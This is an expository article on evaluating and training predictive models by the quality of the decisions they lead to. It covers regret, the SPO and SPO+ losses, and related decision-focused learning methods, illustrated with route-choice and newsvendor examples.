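# Evaluating AI predictions by the decisions they lead to, rather than by their accuracy

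## How a prediction becomes a decision, and two ways to score it

Decision-based evaluation scores a predictive model by the results of acting on its predictions. Evaluators more commonly score a model by its accuracy, meaning how close its predictions came to what happened. Both ideas have a long history in weather forecasting and economics, and both now apply to machine-learning systems that route vehicles, schedule power plants or pick investments. The choice of score matters because the more accurate of two models can lead to worse decisions, in which case the two scores rank the models in opposite orders.

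*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) describes a vehicle routing problem that has to be solved several times a day. A model uses data on traffic, weather and holidays to predict the travel time on every stretch of road. A solver (a program that searches for the best plan) then chooses routes as if those predictions were correct. Vehicles drive the routes, and their actual travel times depend on the real traffic. This approach, called predict-then-optimize, first predicts the unknown quantities and then chooses the action that would be best if the predictions were true. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın Grado, 2026) describes a similar shift in AI generally, from prediction towards systems that recommend decisions and sometimes automate them.

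In symbols, let $x$ be the data, $c$ the unknown quantities (here the true travel times) and $\hat c$ the model's prediction of them from $x$. An action $w$ comes from a set $S$ of permitted actions and costs $f(w,c)$. Predict-then-optimize chooses

$$w^*(\hat c)=\arg\min_{w\in S} f(w,\hat c),$$

the action that would be cheapest if $\hat c$ were right. There are now two places to measure an error. A prediction loss compares $\hat c$ with $c$, for instance by the squared error $(\hat c-c)^2$. The decision loss is the cost that the chosen action really incurs, $f(w^*(\hat c),c)$. Subtract the cost of the best action that full knowledge would have allowed, and the result is the regret:

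$$\text{regret}=f(w^*(\hat c),c)-f(w^*(c),c).$$

In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) use the same setup but call decision loss "task loss". They point out that the term subtracted to get regret does not depend on the model, so the model with the lowest average decision loss also has the lowest average regret. Regret is just easier to interpret, because it is zero when the decision is the best one possible.

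Prediction losses come in many kinds. These are the basic terms:

- Classification accuracy is the share of yes/no (or multiple-category) predictions that turned out right.
- Mean squared error is the average of $(\hat c-c)^2$ over all cases.
- The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability: the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
- Log loss is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so a confident miss costs a great deal.
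- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random case in which the event happened has a higher score than a random case in which it did not.
- Calibration is a property more than a score: events given probability $p$ happen in a fraction $p$ of cases.

These measures disagree with one another even when no decision is involved. The meteorologists' reference site *Forecast verification* gives a made-up year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct "no rain" days, for a classification accuracy of 83%. A forecaster who said "no rain" every day would still score 71%. AUC ignores calibration, so halving every probability in a set of forecasts leaves it unchanged. Glahn (2004), reviewing a textbook on verification, objected to its heavy use of the ROC curve for this reason. The Brier score and log loss avoid this problem because they are proper scoring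 rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Bröcker and Smith (2006) argue in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way. But none of these measures accounts for the cost of acting on the forecast.

### A driver with two routes

Suppose a driver can choose between route A, which always takes 10 minutes, and route B, which takes 9 minutes on dry days and 12 on wet days. Dry and wet days are equally common, and the driver knows the weather before leaving. Two models predict the travel time on route B.

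| | B on a dry day | B on a wet day | Mean squared error | Driver's choice | Mean regret (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 9 | 12 | 0 | B when dry, A when wet | 0 |
| Model 1 | 10.5 | 12 | 1.125 | always A | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | B when dry, A when wet | 0 |

Model 1 is exactly right on wet days and 1.5 minutes too high on dry ones, so its mean squared error is 1.125. It predicts 10.5 minutes on dry days and 12 on wet ones. Both are longer than the 10 minutes A takes, so a driver who trusts the model always takes A and loses a minute on every dry day. Model 2 is off by three minutes every day, so its mean squared error is 9, eight times as large. It predicts 15 minutes on wet days and 6 on dry ones, even though the drive never takes less than 9. But its predictions are above 10 on wet days and below 10 on dry ones, so a driver who trusts it always takes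 the faster road.

Lowering Model 1's dry-day prediction from 10.5 to 10.01 cuts the mean squared error from 1.125 to 0.51 but saves the driver no time. Lowering it further, to 9.99, eliminates the regret even though the error barely changes (0.49). The driver's choice depends only on whether the prediction is above or below 10, so any prediction below 10, however inaccurate, adds no minutes to the drive.

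A decision loss depends on the particular decision, so a different use of the same predictions can reverse the ranking. If a new bypass cuts route A to 7 minutes, A becomes the faster road in all weathers. A driver who follows Model 2 still takes B on dry days, because the model predicts 6 minutes for B. Model 2's mean regret rises to 1 minute, while Model 1's is now zero. Anyone who uses Model 2's prediction to decide when to leave for an appointment by route B on a dry day will also arrive three minutes late.

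### What changes when predictions are perfect

If $\hat c=c$, squared error is zero. Regret is also zero, because the action that looks best is the best action. A model that predicts $c$ perfectly therefore minimizes both losses, with no trade-off between them.

Being close to perfect also helps, in a limited way. On the two routes, regret can never exceed the size of the prediction error. To take B by mistake, the driver must have seen a prediction of 10 or less for a drive that really takes more than 10, so the minutes lost fit inside the gap between prediction and truth; the same goes for taking A by mistake. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial (which uses "decision loss" for what is here called regret), gives the general version for costs that are linear in $c$:

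$$c^\top\big(w^*(\hat c)-w^*(c)\big)\;\le\;(c-\hat c)^\top\big(w^*(\hat c)-w^*(c)\big)\;\le\;\|\hat c-c\|_*\cdot\mathrm{diam}(S).$$

The left side is the regret. The first inequality holds because $w^*(\hat c)$ minimizes the predicted cost, so $\hat c^\top(w^*(\hat c)-w^*(c))$ cannot be positive. The second inequality bounds the remaining term by the size of the prediction error times $\mathrm{diam}(S)$, the greatest distance between any two permitted actions.

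So better predictions lower the maximum possible regret, but they do not determine a model's actual regret. Model 1 has a mean absolute error of 0.75 minutes and a regret of 0.5, while Model 2 has a mean absolute error of 3 minutes and a regret of 0. Mandi and colleagues make the same point with a knapsack that has room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predicting values of 1.5 and 3 gives a squared error of 1 and leads to the right item. Predicting 2.5 and 2 gives the same squared error but leads to the wrong item, for a regret of 0.5. Predicting 0.5 and 3 gives a squared error of 4 but still leads to the right item.

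Real models always have some error, and the training loss determines where that error falls. In an example of Liu's, one route costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather, that runs from 0 to 8. The better route changes near $x=1$. A least-squares fit puts the switch at $x=4$, while another fit puts it in the right place despite matching the data much less well overall. Least squares gives errors above $x=4$, where the better route is obvious, the same weight as errors near $x=1$, where they can change the choice.

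Even the best possible prediction can leave some regret. If the driver has to choose before knowing the weather, the best prediction for route B is its average, 10.5 minutes. The driver then rightly takes A every day but still has a mean regret of half a minute, because regret compares each choice with the best one in hindsight. No model can remove this regret. Liu shows that when the objective is linear in the unknown quantity, the true average is enough to make the best decision. In that case, the mean regret of any other prediction is this unavoidable amount plus exactly the regret it would have if the outcome always equaled the average.

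With other kinds of cost, even a perfect forecast of the average can lead to a poor decision. Suppose a shopkeeper pays 1 for each unit of stock and loses 4 for each sale missed because stock runs out, and leftovers are worth nothing. Liu's formula for this textbook case gives the best order as the 75th percentile of demand, the level that demand stays below with probability $(4-1)/4$. Mean demand is usually lower than that, so a shopkeeper who forecast the mean perfectly and ordered that amount would usually order too little.

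### Where the distinction came from

Economists studied the value of forecasts decades before machine learning researchers did. In *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, Nelson and Winter (1960) developed methods for finding the dollar value of weather information, from climatological averages to a perfect forecast. Their results suggested that forecasts could become more valuable without any improvement in skill if forecasters communicated their inferences in a better form.

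The usual reference is a later essay by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which separates three things that people mean by a good forecast. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecast. High quality corresponds to low prediction loss, and high value to low decision loss. The website *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but almost no value because nobody would have planned for anything else. The site also describes the reverse case, in which a model predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. The forecast scores poorly on most standard measures, but it may be very useful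 to the person writing the public forecast.

Murphy added that the relationship between quality and value is inherently nonlinear, and may not even be monotonic unless one accounts for the many facets of quality. A forecast can improve on one measure of quality and become less useful. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote him as saying that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value."

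Murphy applied the idea to assessing forecasts. Bengio (1997), in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, applied it to building the forecaster. The task was to manage a portfolio of 35 Canadian stocks plus cash, using monthly data from December 1984 to February 1995, with a 1% charge on each purchase or sale of stock. Bengio first trained a small neural network to predict each stock's three-month return by minimizing squared error, then passed its outputs to a hand-tuned trading rule. The squared error fell steadily during training, but profits went up and down.

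Bengio then wrote a smooth version of the trading rule, so that gradients could pass through it, and trained the network and the rule together to maximize the portfolio's return after transaction costs. Over a six-year test period, buying and holding all the stocks returned 6.8% a year. The network trained on squared error averaged 9.7%, and the system trained on profit averaged 14.2%.

That gap is large, but there are reasons for caution. The profit-trained system also learned nine parameters of the trading rule, so the two systems differed in more than the network's loss. The averages come from ten runs with different starting weights over the same six years of one market, so the reported spread doesn't include market luck. However, Bengio also repeated the experiment on artificial returns, where training on profit raised the return in excess of buy-and-hold from 4.6% to 6.9%. Twenty years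 later, Elmachtoub and Grigas generalized the idea with the SPO loss, a training loss equal to regret for problems with linear costs.

### Judging, choosing and training

Murphy and Bengio used decision quality for different purposes, and people often shift from one purpose to another when they argue about accuracy. A loss can be used to judge a deployed system, choose between candidate models, or train a model.

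Judging a deployed system requires finding out what happened after people acted. For a navigation service, this means measuring how long drivers spent on the road, including those who ignored the advice. Regret on a test set can't provide this measurement, because it is calculated as if everyone followed the advice.

Choosing between models happens earlier, on stored data. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine learning and actuarial work, uses separate terms for training and evaluation to avoid confusing them: "loss functions" for learning and "scoring functions" for evaluation. It recommends comparing models on test data independent of the training data, with a score that is strictly consistent for the quantity one wants, such as the mean or a particular percentile. A score is strictly consistent for a quantity if only a model that reports that quantity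 gets the best expected score. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026), drawing on results that Patton published in 2020, warns that scores strictly consistent for the same quantity can still rank models in entirely different orders, so evaluators should tell modelers in advance which score they will use. An evaluator can also choose by regret instead, by computing each candidate's regret on the test data and keeping the model with the lowest, whatever loss the candidates were trained on. For example, a developer can coherently train ten models on squared error, pick one by regret, and then judge it by minutes saved.

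A loss used for training, unlike one used for other purposes, needs a slope that shows which way to adjust the parameters. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. In the two-route example, moving Model 1's dry-day prediction from 10.5 to 10.4 lowers the squared error a little but leaves the regret at exactly half a minute, so the slope of the regret doesn't show that the prediction should go down. Liu shows that this is typical of problems with linear costs and a finite number of corner solutions. In these problems, regret is flat almost everywhere as a function of the prediction and jumps where the best action changes. Regret also takes a lot of computation, as Mandi and colleagues note, because the optimization problem must be solved again for every training example on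 every pass through the data.

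## Smart predict-then-optimize: turning regret into a training loss

Much of the research on decision-focused learning, which trains a prediction model to lower decision loss instead of prediction loss, looks for ways around the flatness of regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas start from regret itself. With costs that are linear in the decision, it becomes the SPO loss (from "smart predict, then optimize"):

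$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

Here $c$ lists the true cost of each thing a plan might use, such as a stretch of road, and $\hat c$ lists the predicted costs. A plan $w$ lists how much of each thing it uses. For the driver with two routes, $(1,0)$ means taking A and $(0,1)$ means taking B. The plan's true cost is $c^\top w$, the sum of each true cost times the amount used. The plan $w^*(\hat c)$ has the lowest predicted cost, and $w^*(c)$ has the lowest true cost. On a dry day $c=(10,9)$. Model 1 predicts $(10,10.5)$, so the driver takes A and the SPO loss is $10-9=1$ minute.

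If several plans tie for the lowest predicted cost, the loss is calculated using the one with the highest true cost. Without this rule, a model could get a perfect score by predicting a cost of zero for everything, which would make all plans tie.

Ordinary two-class classification is a special case of minimizing the SPO loss. Let the decision be a number $w$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and let the true cost $c$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The best choice is $-\tfrac12$ when the cost is positive and $+\tfrac12$ when it is negative. A prediction with the right sign leads to the best choice and has a loss of 0, while one with the wrong sign leads to a cost of $+\tfrac12$ instead of $-\tfrac12$, a loss of 1. This is the 0–1 loss, whose average is the share of wrong classifications. Minimizing it is NP-hard in many cases, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves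 every large instance quickly, and minimizing the SPO loss is at least as hard.

In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) use the chain rule to write the slope of regret with respect to a model's parameters as a product of three factors: how regret changes with the decision, how the decision changes with the prediction, and how the prediction changes with the parameters. With linear costs, the second factor is zero almost everywhere, so the slope gives no direction for improving the parameters. On a dry day, for example, the driver's choice changes only when the prediction for route B crosses 10, where regret jumps from 1 to 0.

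### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a surrogate loss, an easier function used in place of the SPO loss. They derive it from the SPO loss by steps that can raise the value but never lower it.

All plans that tie for cheapest under the prediction have the same predicted cost, $\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)$. Subtracting $2\hat c^\top w$ from the cost of such a plan and adding $2\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)$ back therefore changes nothing. Writing $W^*(\hat c)$ for the set of tied plans,

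$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}=\max_{w\in W^*(\hat c)}\big(c^\top w-2\hat c^\top w\big)+2\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

Now let the maximum run over every permitted plan in $S$. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Then replace $\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)$ with $\hat c^\top w^*(c)$, the predicted cost of the plan that is truly best. This cannot be lower than the predicted cost of the plan that looks cheapest. The result is the SPO+ loss:

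$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\big(c^\top w-2\hat c^\top w\big)+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

As a function of $\hat c$, this is a maximum of linear functions plus another linear function, so it is convex: it has no false bottoms where gradient descent could get stuck. (A neural network between the data and $\hat c$ can still create some.)

For the dry day, $c=(10,9)$ and the best plan is B. Model 1 predicts $(10,10.5)$, so $c-2\hat c=(-10,-12)$ and the maximum is $-10$. The other terms are $2\times10.5=21$ and $-9$, so SPO+ is $-10+21-9=2$, while the SPO loss is 1. Model 2 predicts $(10,6)$, so $c-2\hat c=(-10,-3)$ and the maximum is $-3$. The other terms are $2\times6=12$ and $-9$, so SPO+ is $-3+12-9=0$, and the SPO loss is also 0.

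If the model predicts $(10,b)$ on a dry day, SPO+ is $\max(0,\,2b-19)$. This falls by 0.2 when $b$ goes from 10.5 to 10.4, so gradient descent now has a direction to follow. It reaches zero at $b=9.5$ instead of 10, so training continues until the model predicts that B is at least half a minute faster, which is half its true advantage. On a wet day SPO+ is $\max(0,\,22-2b)$. Averaged over both kinds of day, SPO+ is 1 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2, so it ranks them in the same order as regret and the opposite order to squared error.

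The slope of SPO+ is $2\big(w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\big)$. To compute it, the training program runs the solver on the artificial costs $2\hat c-c$ and compares the resulting plan with the best plan under the true costs. For Model 1's dry day, the artificial costs are $(10,12)$, the solver returns A, and the slope is $(-2,2)$. The next training step therefore raises the predicted cost of A and lowers that of B. In the classification case, SPO+ becomes $\max(0,1-2c\hat c)$. This is the same as the hinge loss, which support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) minimize, except for the scale of the prediction.

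### The consistency theorem

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the loss it replaces, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent when the true costs, given the data $x$, meet four conditions:

- Their distribution is continuous, with positive density everywhere.
- The distribution is symmetric about its mean.
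- The mean costs have a single best plan.
- There is more than one permitted plan.

The prediction that minimizes expected SPO+ is then the mean cost, which also leads to the lowest expected regret. Normally distributed noise around the true relationship satisfies the conditions on the distribution.

Predicting the mean also minimizes expected squared error, even when the distribution isn't symmetric, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer SPO+ over least squares. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge this and use experiments to argue for SPO+. They also give counterexamples in which SPO+ fails because the distribution is discrete or skewed.

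Skew is easy to find in travel times. Suppose route A always takes 10 minutes, while B takes 9 minutes on four days out of five and 20 minutes on the fifth, when there is a jam that nobody can foresee. B averages 11.2 minutes, so the driver should take A. Let $g$ be B's predicted advantage, the prediction for A minus the prediction for B. Expected SPO+ is

$$0.8\max(0,\,1-2g)+0.2\max(0,\,10+2g).$$

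This is lowest at $g=0.5$, where it equals 2.2. At the true average advantage, $g=-1.2$, it is 4.24. A model trained on SPO+ would predict that B is half a minute faster, and the driver would take B every day even though it is slower on average. Least squares would predict 11.2 minutes for B, which would lead to the right choice. The minimum would stay at $g=0.5$ even if the jam lasted an hour, because here it depends only on how often each road is faster. Real travel times vary continuously, but a little extra variation would not remove the skew.

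The theorem also doesn't cover how many examples training needs, or models that cannot represent the true relationship. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DFF* that with limited data, decision-focused training may fail to converge or may settle on a poor solution. They also found, on a shortest-path problem, that predictions trained on squared error kept roughly the distribution of the true costs, while those trained on SPO+ and two other decision-focused losses had a very different distribution. Regret does little to prevent this, since doubling every predicted travel time doesn't change which route is chosen.

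Their remedy is to keep an existing prediction model and add a small correction layer trained on decision loss. The layer multiplies each prediction by a factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=10\%$, it could lower Model 1's dry-day prediction from 10.5 to 9.45, which is low enough for the driver to choose the right road. The correction can raise the root-mean-square error by at most $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square size of the original predictions. It also works on models that have no usable slopes, such as decision trees and traffic simulators.

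### Other ways to train on decisions

**Differentiating through the optimizer.** Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, include the solver in the training loop. Their model, with parameters $\theta$, predicts a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. A solver finds the action $z^*$ with the lowest expected cost under that distribution. Training then computes the cost of $z^*$ under the demand that actually occurred and uses the chain rule to differentiate that cost through $z^*$ with respect to $\theta$.

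The difficult part is finding how $z^*$ moves when $\theta$ changes. With one decision and no constraints, the expected cost $F(z,\theta)$ has zero slope at its minimum. If $\theta$ changes slightly, $z^*$ has to move just enough to keep the slope at zero, so

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}=-\frac{\partial^2F/\partial z\,\partial\theta}{\partial^2F/\partial z^2}.$$

When the problem has constraints, Donti and colleagues differentiate the KKT conditions, the equations that hold at a constrained optimum, and get a system of linear equations to solve. This works when the costs are curved (strongly convex), but with linear costs the denominator above is zero.

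A common fix is to add a small quadratic term to the linear problem. In the two-route example, the driver then splits trips between the roads instead of switching all at once. If the added term is half the sum of the squared shares, the share of trips on B is $\tfrac12+(10-b)/2$ for predictions $b$ between 9 and 11. Lowering the prediction from 10.5 to 10.4 raises B's share from 25% to 30%, so a slightly better prediction now saves a little time on dry days. Above 11, B's share stays at zero, so the slope is zero again.

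**Random perturbation.** Another way to smooth the decision is to add random noise to the prediction, solve the problem with the noisy prediction, and average the results over many draws. *Decision-Focused Learning without Decision-Making* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method of this kind by Berthet and colleagues as replacing the decision loss with its average over a neighborhood of the prediction. If the noise on route B is normal with a standard deviation of one minute, the noisy prediction falls below 10 in about 31% of draws when the original prediction is 10.5, and in about 34% when it is 10.4. The average regret therefore has a slope, but the solver has to run again for each draw.

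**Learned local losses.** Shah and colleagues use random noise before training instead of during it. For each training example, they sample many possible predictions near the true values, run the solver on each, and record the resulting decision loss. They then fit a simple convex function to the results, such as a squared error with a separate weight for each quantity. One version uses different weights for predictions that are too high and too low. On a dry day, for example, this version could penalize high predictions for B heavily and low ones hardly at all.

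The prediction model then trains on the fitted functions without calling the solver again. The method treats the solver as a black box and doesn't require linear costs. But it needs many solver calls at the start. It also assumes that the model's predictions will be close to the true values, because the fitted functions are reliable only there.

**Decision trees.** A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by asking yes/no questions, and makes the same prediction for every case in a leaf. The usual training algorithm tries many possible questions and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. It doesn't use the slope of the loss, so Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, can train trees on the SPO loss itself. When costs are linear, the best plan for a leaf is also easy to find, because it is the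 plan with the lowest total cost under the leaf's average costs.

They illustrate this with two roads whose travel times depend on a feature $x$ between 0 and 1. One road is faster below $x=0.28$ and the other is faster above it. A tree trained on SPO loss makes its first split at this point. CART, the standard algorithm, minimizes squared error and splits at 0.62 instead. Road 1 then looks faster on both sides of the split, so the tree recommends it everywhere and is wrong for 28% of values of $x$. CART needs four levels of splits to come close to the right boundary, and a small data set may not support a tree that deep. Forests of SPO trees don't always lead to the best decisions, though. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Butler and Kwon in which gradient boosting, another way of combining trees, led to better decisions in some settings despite training on squared error.

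The simplest approach, reweighting, keeps the prediction loss but changes how much each example counts. Lawless and Zhou train a model normally, measure its regret on each training example, and retrain with more weight on the high-regret examples. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) refines the weights by dividing each example's regret by its prediction loss. An example with zero regret gets the average weight, since a weight of zero would drop it from training. Further rounds of reweighting don't help much. Schutte and colleagues suggest that each new round shifts weight to the examples the previous round neglected, which reverses some of the previous round's improvement.

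### Saving solver calls

Solving the optimization problem over and over is the main cost of most of these methods. Berden and colleagues avoid it for linear problems with a loss called LAVA. The permitted plans in such a problem form a shape with flat faces and corners, and a corner is the cheapest plan exactly when none of its neighboring corners is cheaper. Before training, their program finds the neighbors of each example's best plan. During training, it only has to compare predicted costs:

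$$\ell_{\text{LAVA}}=\sum_{w'\ \text{next to}\ w^*(c)}\max\big(\hat c^\top w^*(c)-\hat c^\top w',\,-\epsilon\big).$$

On a dry day, B's only neighbor is A. The loss is the predicted time for B minus the predicted time for A, and it stops decreasing once B is predicted to be faster by the margin $\epsilon$, which Berden and colleagues set to 0.1. Removing this limit raised regret on randomly generated problems from 0.016 to 0.166 of total cost.

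LAVA needs only the best plan for each example, so it works even when the true costs are missing from the data. Its weak point is the search for neighbors, which becomes slow when many constraints meet at the same corner, as they do in shortest-path problems. The shortest-path problem on a 5-by-5 grid was the smallest problem that Berden and colleagues tested, but it took LAVA the longest.

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, reduce a different cost. They show that, for curved costs and as long as the same constraints stay binding, the slope of regret is

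$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{regret}=P\,(\hat c-c).$$

The slope of squared error is proportional to the prediction error $\hat c-c$. The matrix $P$ rescales this error by the curvature of the costs and removes the parts that cannot affect the decision. In the smoothed version of the two routes, an error that adds the same number of minutes to both roads doesn't change the decision, so $P$ subtracts the average error. Model 1's dry-day error of $(0,1.5)$ becomes $(-0.75,0.75)$, so training raises the prediction for A as well as lowering the one for B.

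This method, PEAR, still calls the solver for each example on each pass, but it finds the slope by solving a small system of linear equations rather than differentiating through the solver. On a shortest-path benchmark, it trained in 24 to 38 seconds. SPO+ took 42 to 49 seconds and reached similar regret, while training on squared error took less than 10 seconds. Linear problems need an added quadratic term, and even then the slope can be so small that Lee and colleagues add back some of the error that the projection removed.

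Schutte and colleagues go further and change squared error itself. Their one-sided loss ignores predictions that are too low for costs in the best plan or too high for costs outside it, because neither error does any harm to the decision. Model 2's three-minute errors are all of these kinds, so its one-sided loss is zero. They also divide the predicted and true costs by their overall size before comparing them, because only relative costs affect the choice.

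They count the solver calls that different methods need. For 1,000 training examples and 100 passes through the data, when the best plans are not known in advance, their formulas give:

| Training method | Solver calls |
| --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0 |
| Squared error with regret weights | 1,000 |
| One-sided loss with rescaling | 1,000 |
| LAVA | 1,000, on a simplified problem if plans must be whole numbers |
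| SPO+ | 101,000 |
| Random perturbation, one draw at a time | 101,000 |

The savings allowed Schutte and colleagues to train on traveling-salesperson problems with up to 1,000 stops. Some versions of SPO+ still led to better decisions than the new losses, mostly after longer training. The new losses also did poorly on a problem of choosing among 500 or 1,000 houses, where one shared model predicts each price separately.

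### Nonlinear costs and uncertain constraints

Most of this theory assumes that costs are linear and that the planner knows which plans are possible. Under these assumptions, the planner only needs to predict the mean of each unknown cost. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must buy papers before knowing how many people will want one. Costs there are not linear in demand, so predicting mean demand may not be enough to choose the best order.

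The shopkeeper described earlier faces this problem. Ordering one more unit costs 1 and saves 4 if demand exceeds the current order, so the shopkeeper should keep adding units until the chance of running out falls to one in four. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best order is 75, with an average cost of 87.5. A shopkeeper who forecast mean demand perfectly and ordered that amount, 50, would pay 100 on average.

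The cost here bends at the point where demand equals the order, so the average cost over all levels of demand differs from the cost at average demand. For a single product, predicting the right percentile of demand solves this problem. Regret is also a convenient training loss in this case, equal to 1 for each unit left over and 3 for each sale missed. Statisticians call this the pinball loss and use it to estimate percentiles. It slopes on both sides of its minimum, so the problem of flat regret doesn't arise.

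With several products or more complicated costs, there may be no single number per unknown that leads to the best decision. Liu cites counterexamples by Er and Liu for a newsvendor problem with several items. Balancing a portfolio's return against its risk is similarly difficult, because risk depends on how investments move together, which a list of predicted returns doesn't show. The model then has to predict a whole distribution, as in Donti and colleagues' inventory problem, where large shortages and surpluses cost disproportionately more. The solver has to minimize the average cost over that distribution instead of solving for one set of numbers.

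Uncertainty about which plans are possible causes the same problem. One can rewrite the newsvendor problem so that its costs are linear and demand appears only in the constraint that sales cannot exceed either demand or stock. Putting mean demand into that constraint makes an order of 50 appear to cost 50, with no missed sales, when its actual average cost is 100.

In other problems, a plan based on the prediction may be impossible to carry out, as when the parcels for a delivery round don't fit in the van. The plan's regret is then undefined until someone decides what happens to the remaining parcels. Donti and colleagues describe the common practice of adding a penalty to the cost for each broken constraint. Liu notes that some methods do well in experiments if a further step repairs the plan. In either case, the training loss depends partly on a rule the designer chose.

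## When training on decisions improves decisions

The consistency theorem for SPO+ assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model. In practice, data is limited, and so is the family of models, which might include only straight lines or shallow trees. Whether decision-focused learning helps then depends largely on whether that family contains the true relationship. If it does, and there is enough data, fitting the model for accuracy leads to lower regret. Training on decisions usually leads to lower regret when the model is misspecified, meaning that the family doesn't contain the true relationship.

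### The shopkeeper's two estimates

The shopkeeper from earlier pays 1 for each unit of stock and loses 4 for each missed sale, so the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. Suppose daily demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20. The shopkeeper knows all this but must estimate the mean from the records of $n$ past days. The 75th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.674 standard deviations above its mean, so the best order is the mean plus 13.5.

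Ordinary fitting averages the recorded demands and adds 13.5 to set the order. Decision-focused training instead chooses the value of the mean that would have led to the lowest total cost over the past $n$ days. Since the order is always 13.5 above that value, this is equivalent to choosing the order that would have cost the least on those days, which is the 75th percentile of the recorded demands.

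Both methods get closer to the right order as the number of records grows, but ordinary fitting, which uses the average, gives a steadier order. By the textbook formulas for large samples, the variance of the order is $400/n$ with ordinary fitting and about $743/n$ with decision-focused training. Near the best order, regret grows with the square of the error, so the average regret with decision-focused training is about 1.86 times that with ordinary fitting.

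The difference comes from how much of the data each method uses. If demand on one slow day had been 35 instead of 20, the average would rise, but the 75th percentile of the records would stay the same. The percentile depends on how many days fall on each side of it, and hardly at all on how far away they are. When demand really is normal with a known spread, the exact demand on a slow day helps estimate the mean and therefore the 75th percentile, but decision-focused training doesn't use that information.

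Now suppose that demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, while the shopkeeper still assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. Ordinary fitting finds the true mean, 50, and leads to an order of 63.5, when the best order is 75. More data won't fix this. Decision-focused training settles on a mean of 61.5, which is too high, but this error cancels the error in the assumed shape, so adding 13.5 gives the best order of 75.

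| | Ordinary fitting, 100 days | Decision-focused, 100 days | Ordinary fitting, 1,000 days | Decision-focused, 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed shape is right | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Assumed shape is wrong | 2.82 | 0.38 | 2.67 | 0.04 |

These figures are the average extra cost per day, calculated with the same large-sample formulas. They measure regret against the best order someone could place knowing the distribution of demand but not tomorrow's demand, so they exclude unavoidable regret. The theoretical papers below define regret the same way.

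### The general result

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that the shopkeeper's case is typical of problems with smooth, nonlinear costs. They compare three methods:

- Estimate-then-optimize fits the model by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the parameters under which the recorded data are most probable, and then optimizes.
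- Integrated estimation-optimization picks the parameters that lead to the cheapest decisions on the recorded data. This is decision-focused learning.
- Sample average approximation uses no model of demand and picks the decision that would have been cheapest on the recorded data.

If the model family contains the truth, the regret of all three methods shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/n$. To compare them, Elmachtoub and colleagues multiply each regret by $n$ and look at the distribution it settles into, $G$. For every threshold $t$,

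$$P(G_{\text{estimate}}>t)\;\le\;P(G_{\text{integrated}}>t)\;\le\;P(G_{\text{sample}}>t).$$

For any given amount of regret, ordinary fitting is no more likely than decision-focused training to exceed it, which is a stronger result than a comparison of averages. The result also holds when decisions must satisfy known constraints. When features such as the weather are included, the two model-based methods still rank in the same order.

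The reason is fairly simple, although the proof isn't. The expected cost has zero slope at the best decision. If $\theta_0$ is the true parameter vector and $\hat\theta$ the estimate, regret near the truth is therefore roughly

$$\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the expected cost curves. Both methods have the same $H$, so the one with the smaller estimation error has the smaller regret. A classical result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, implies that in large samples maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance among well-behaved estimators. Choosing parameters by their decision cost can tie with it but not beat it.

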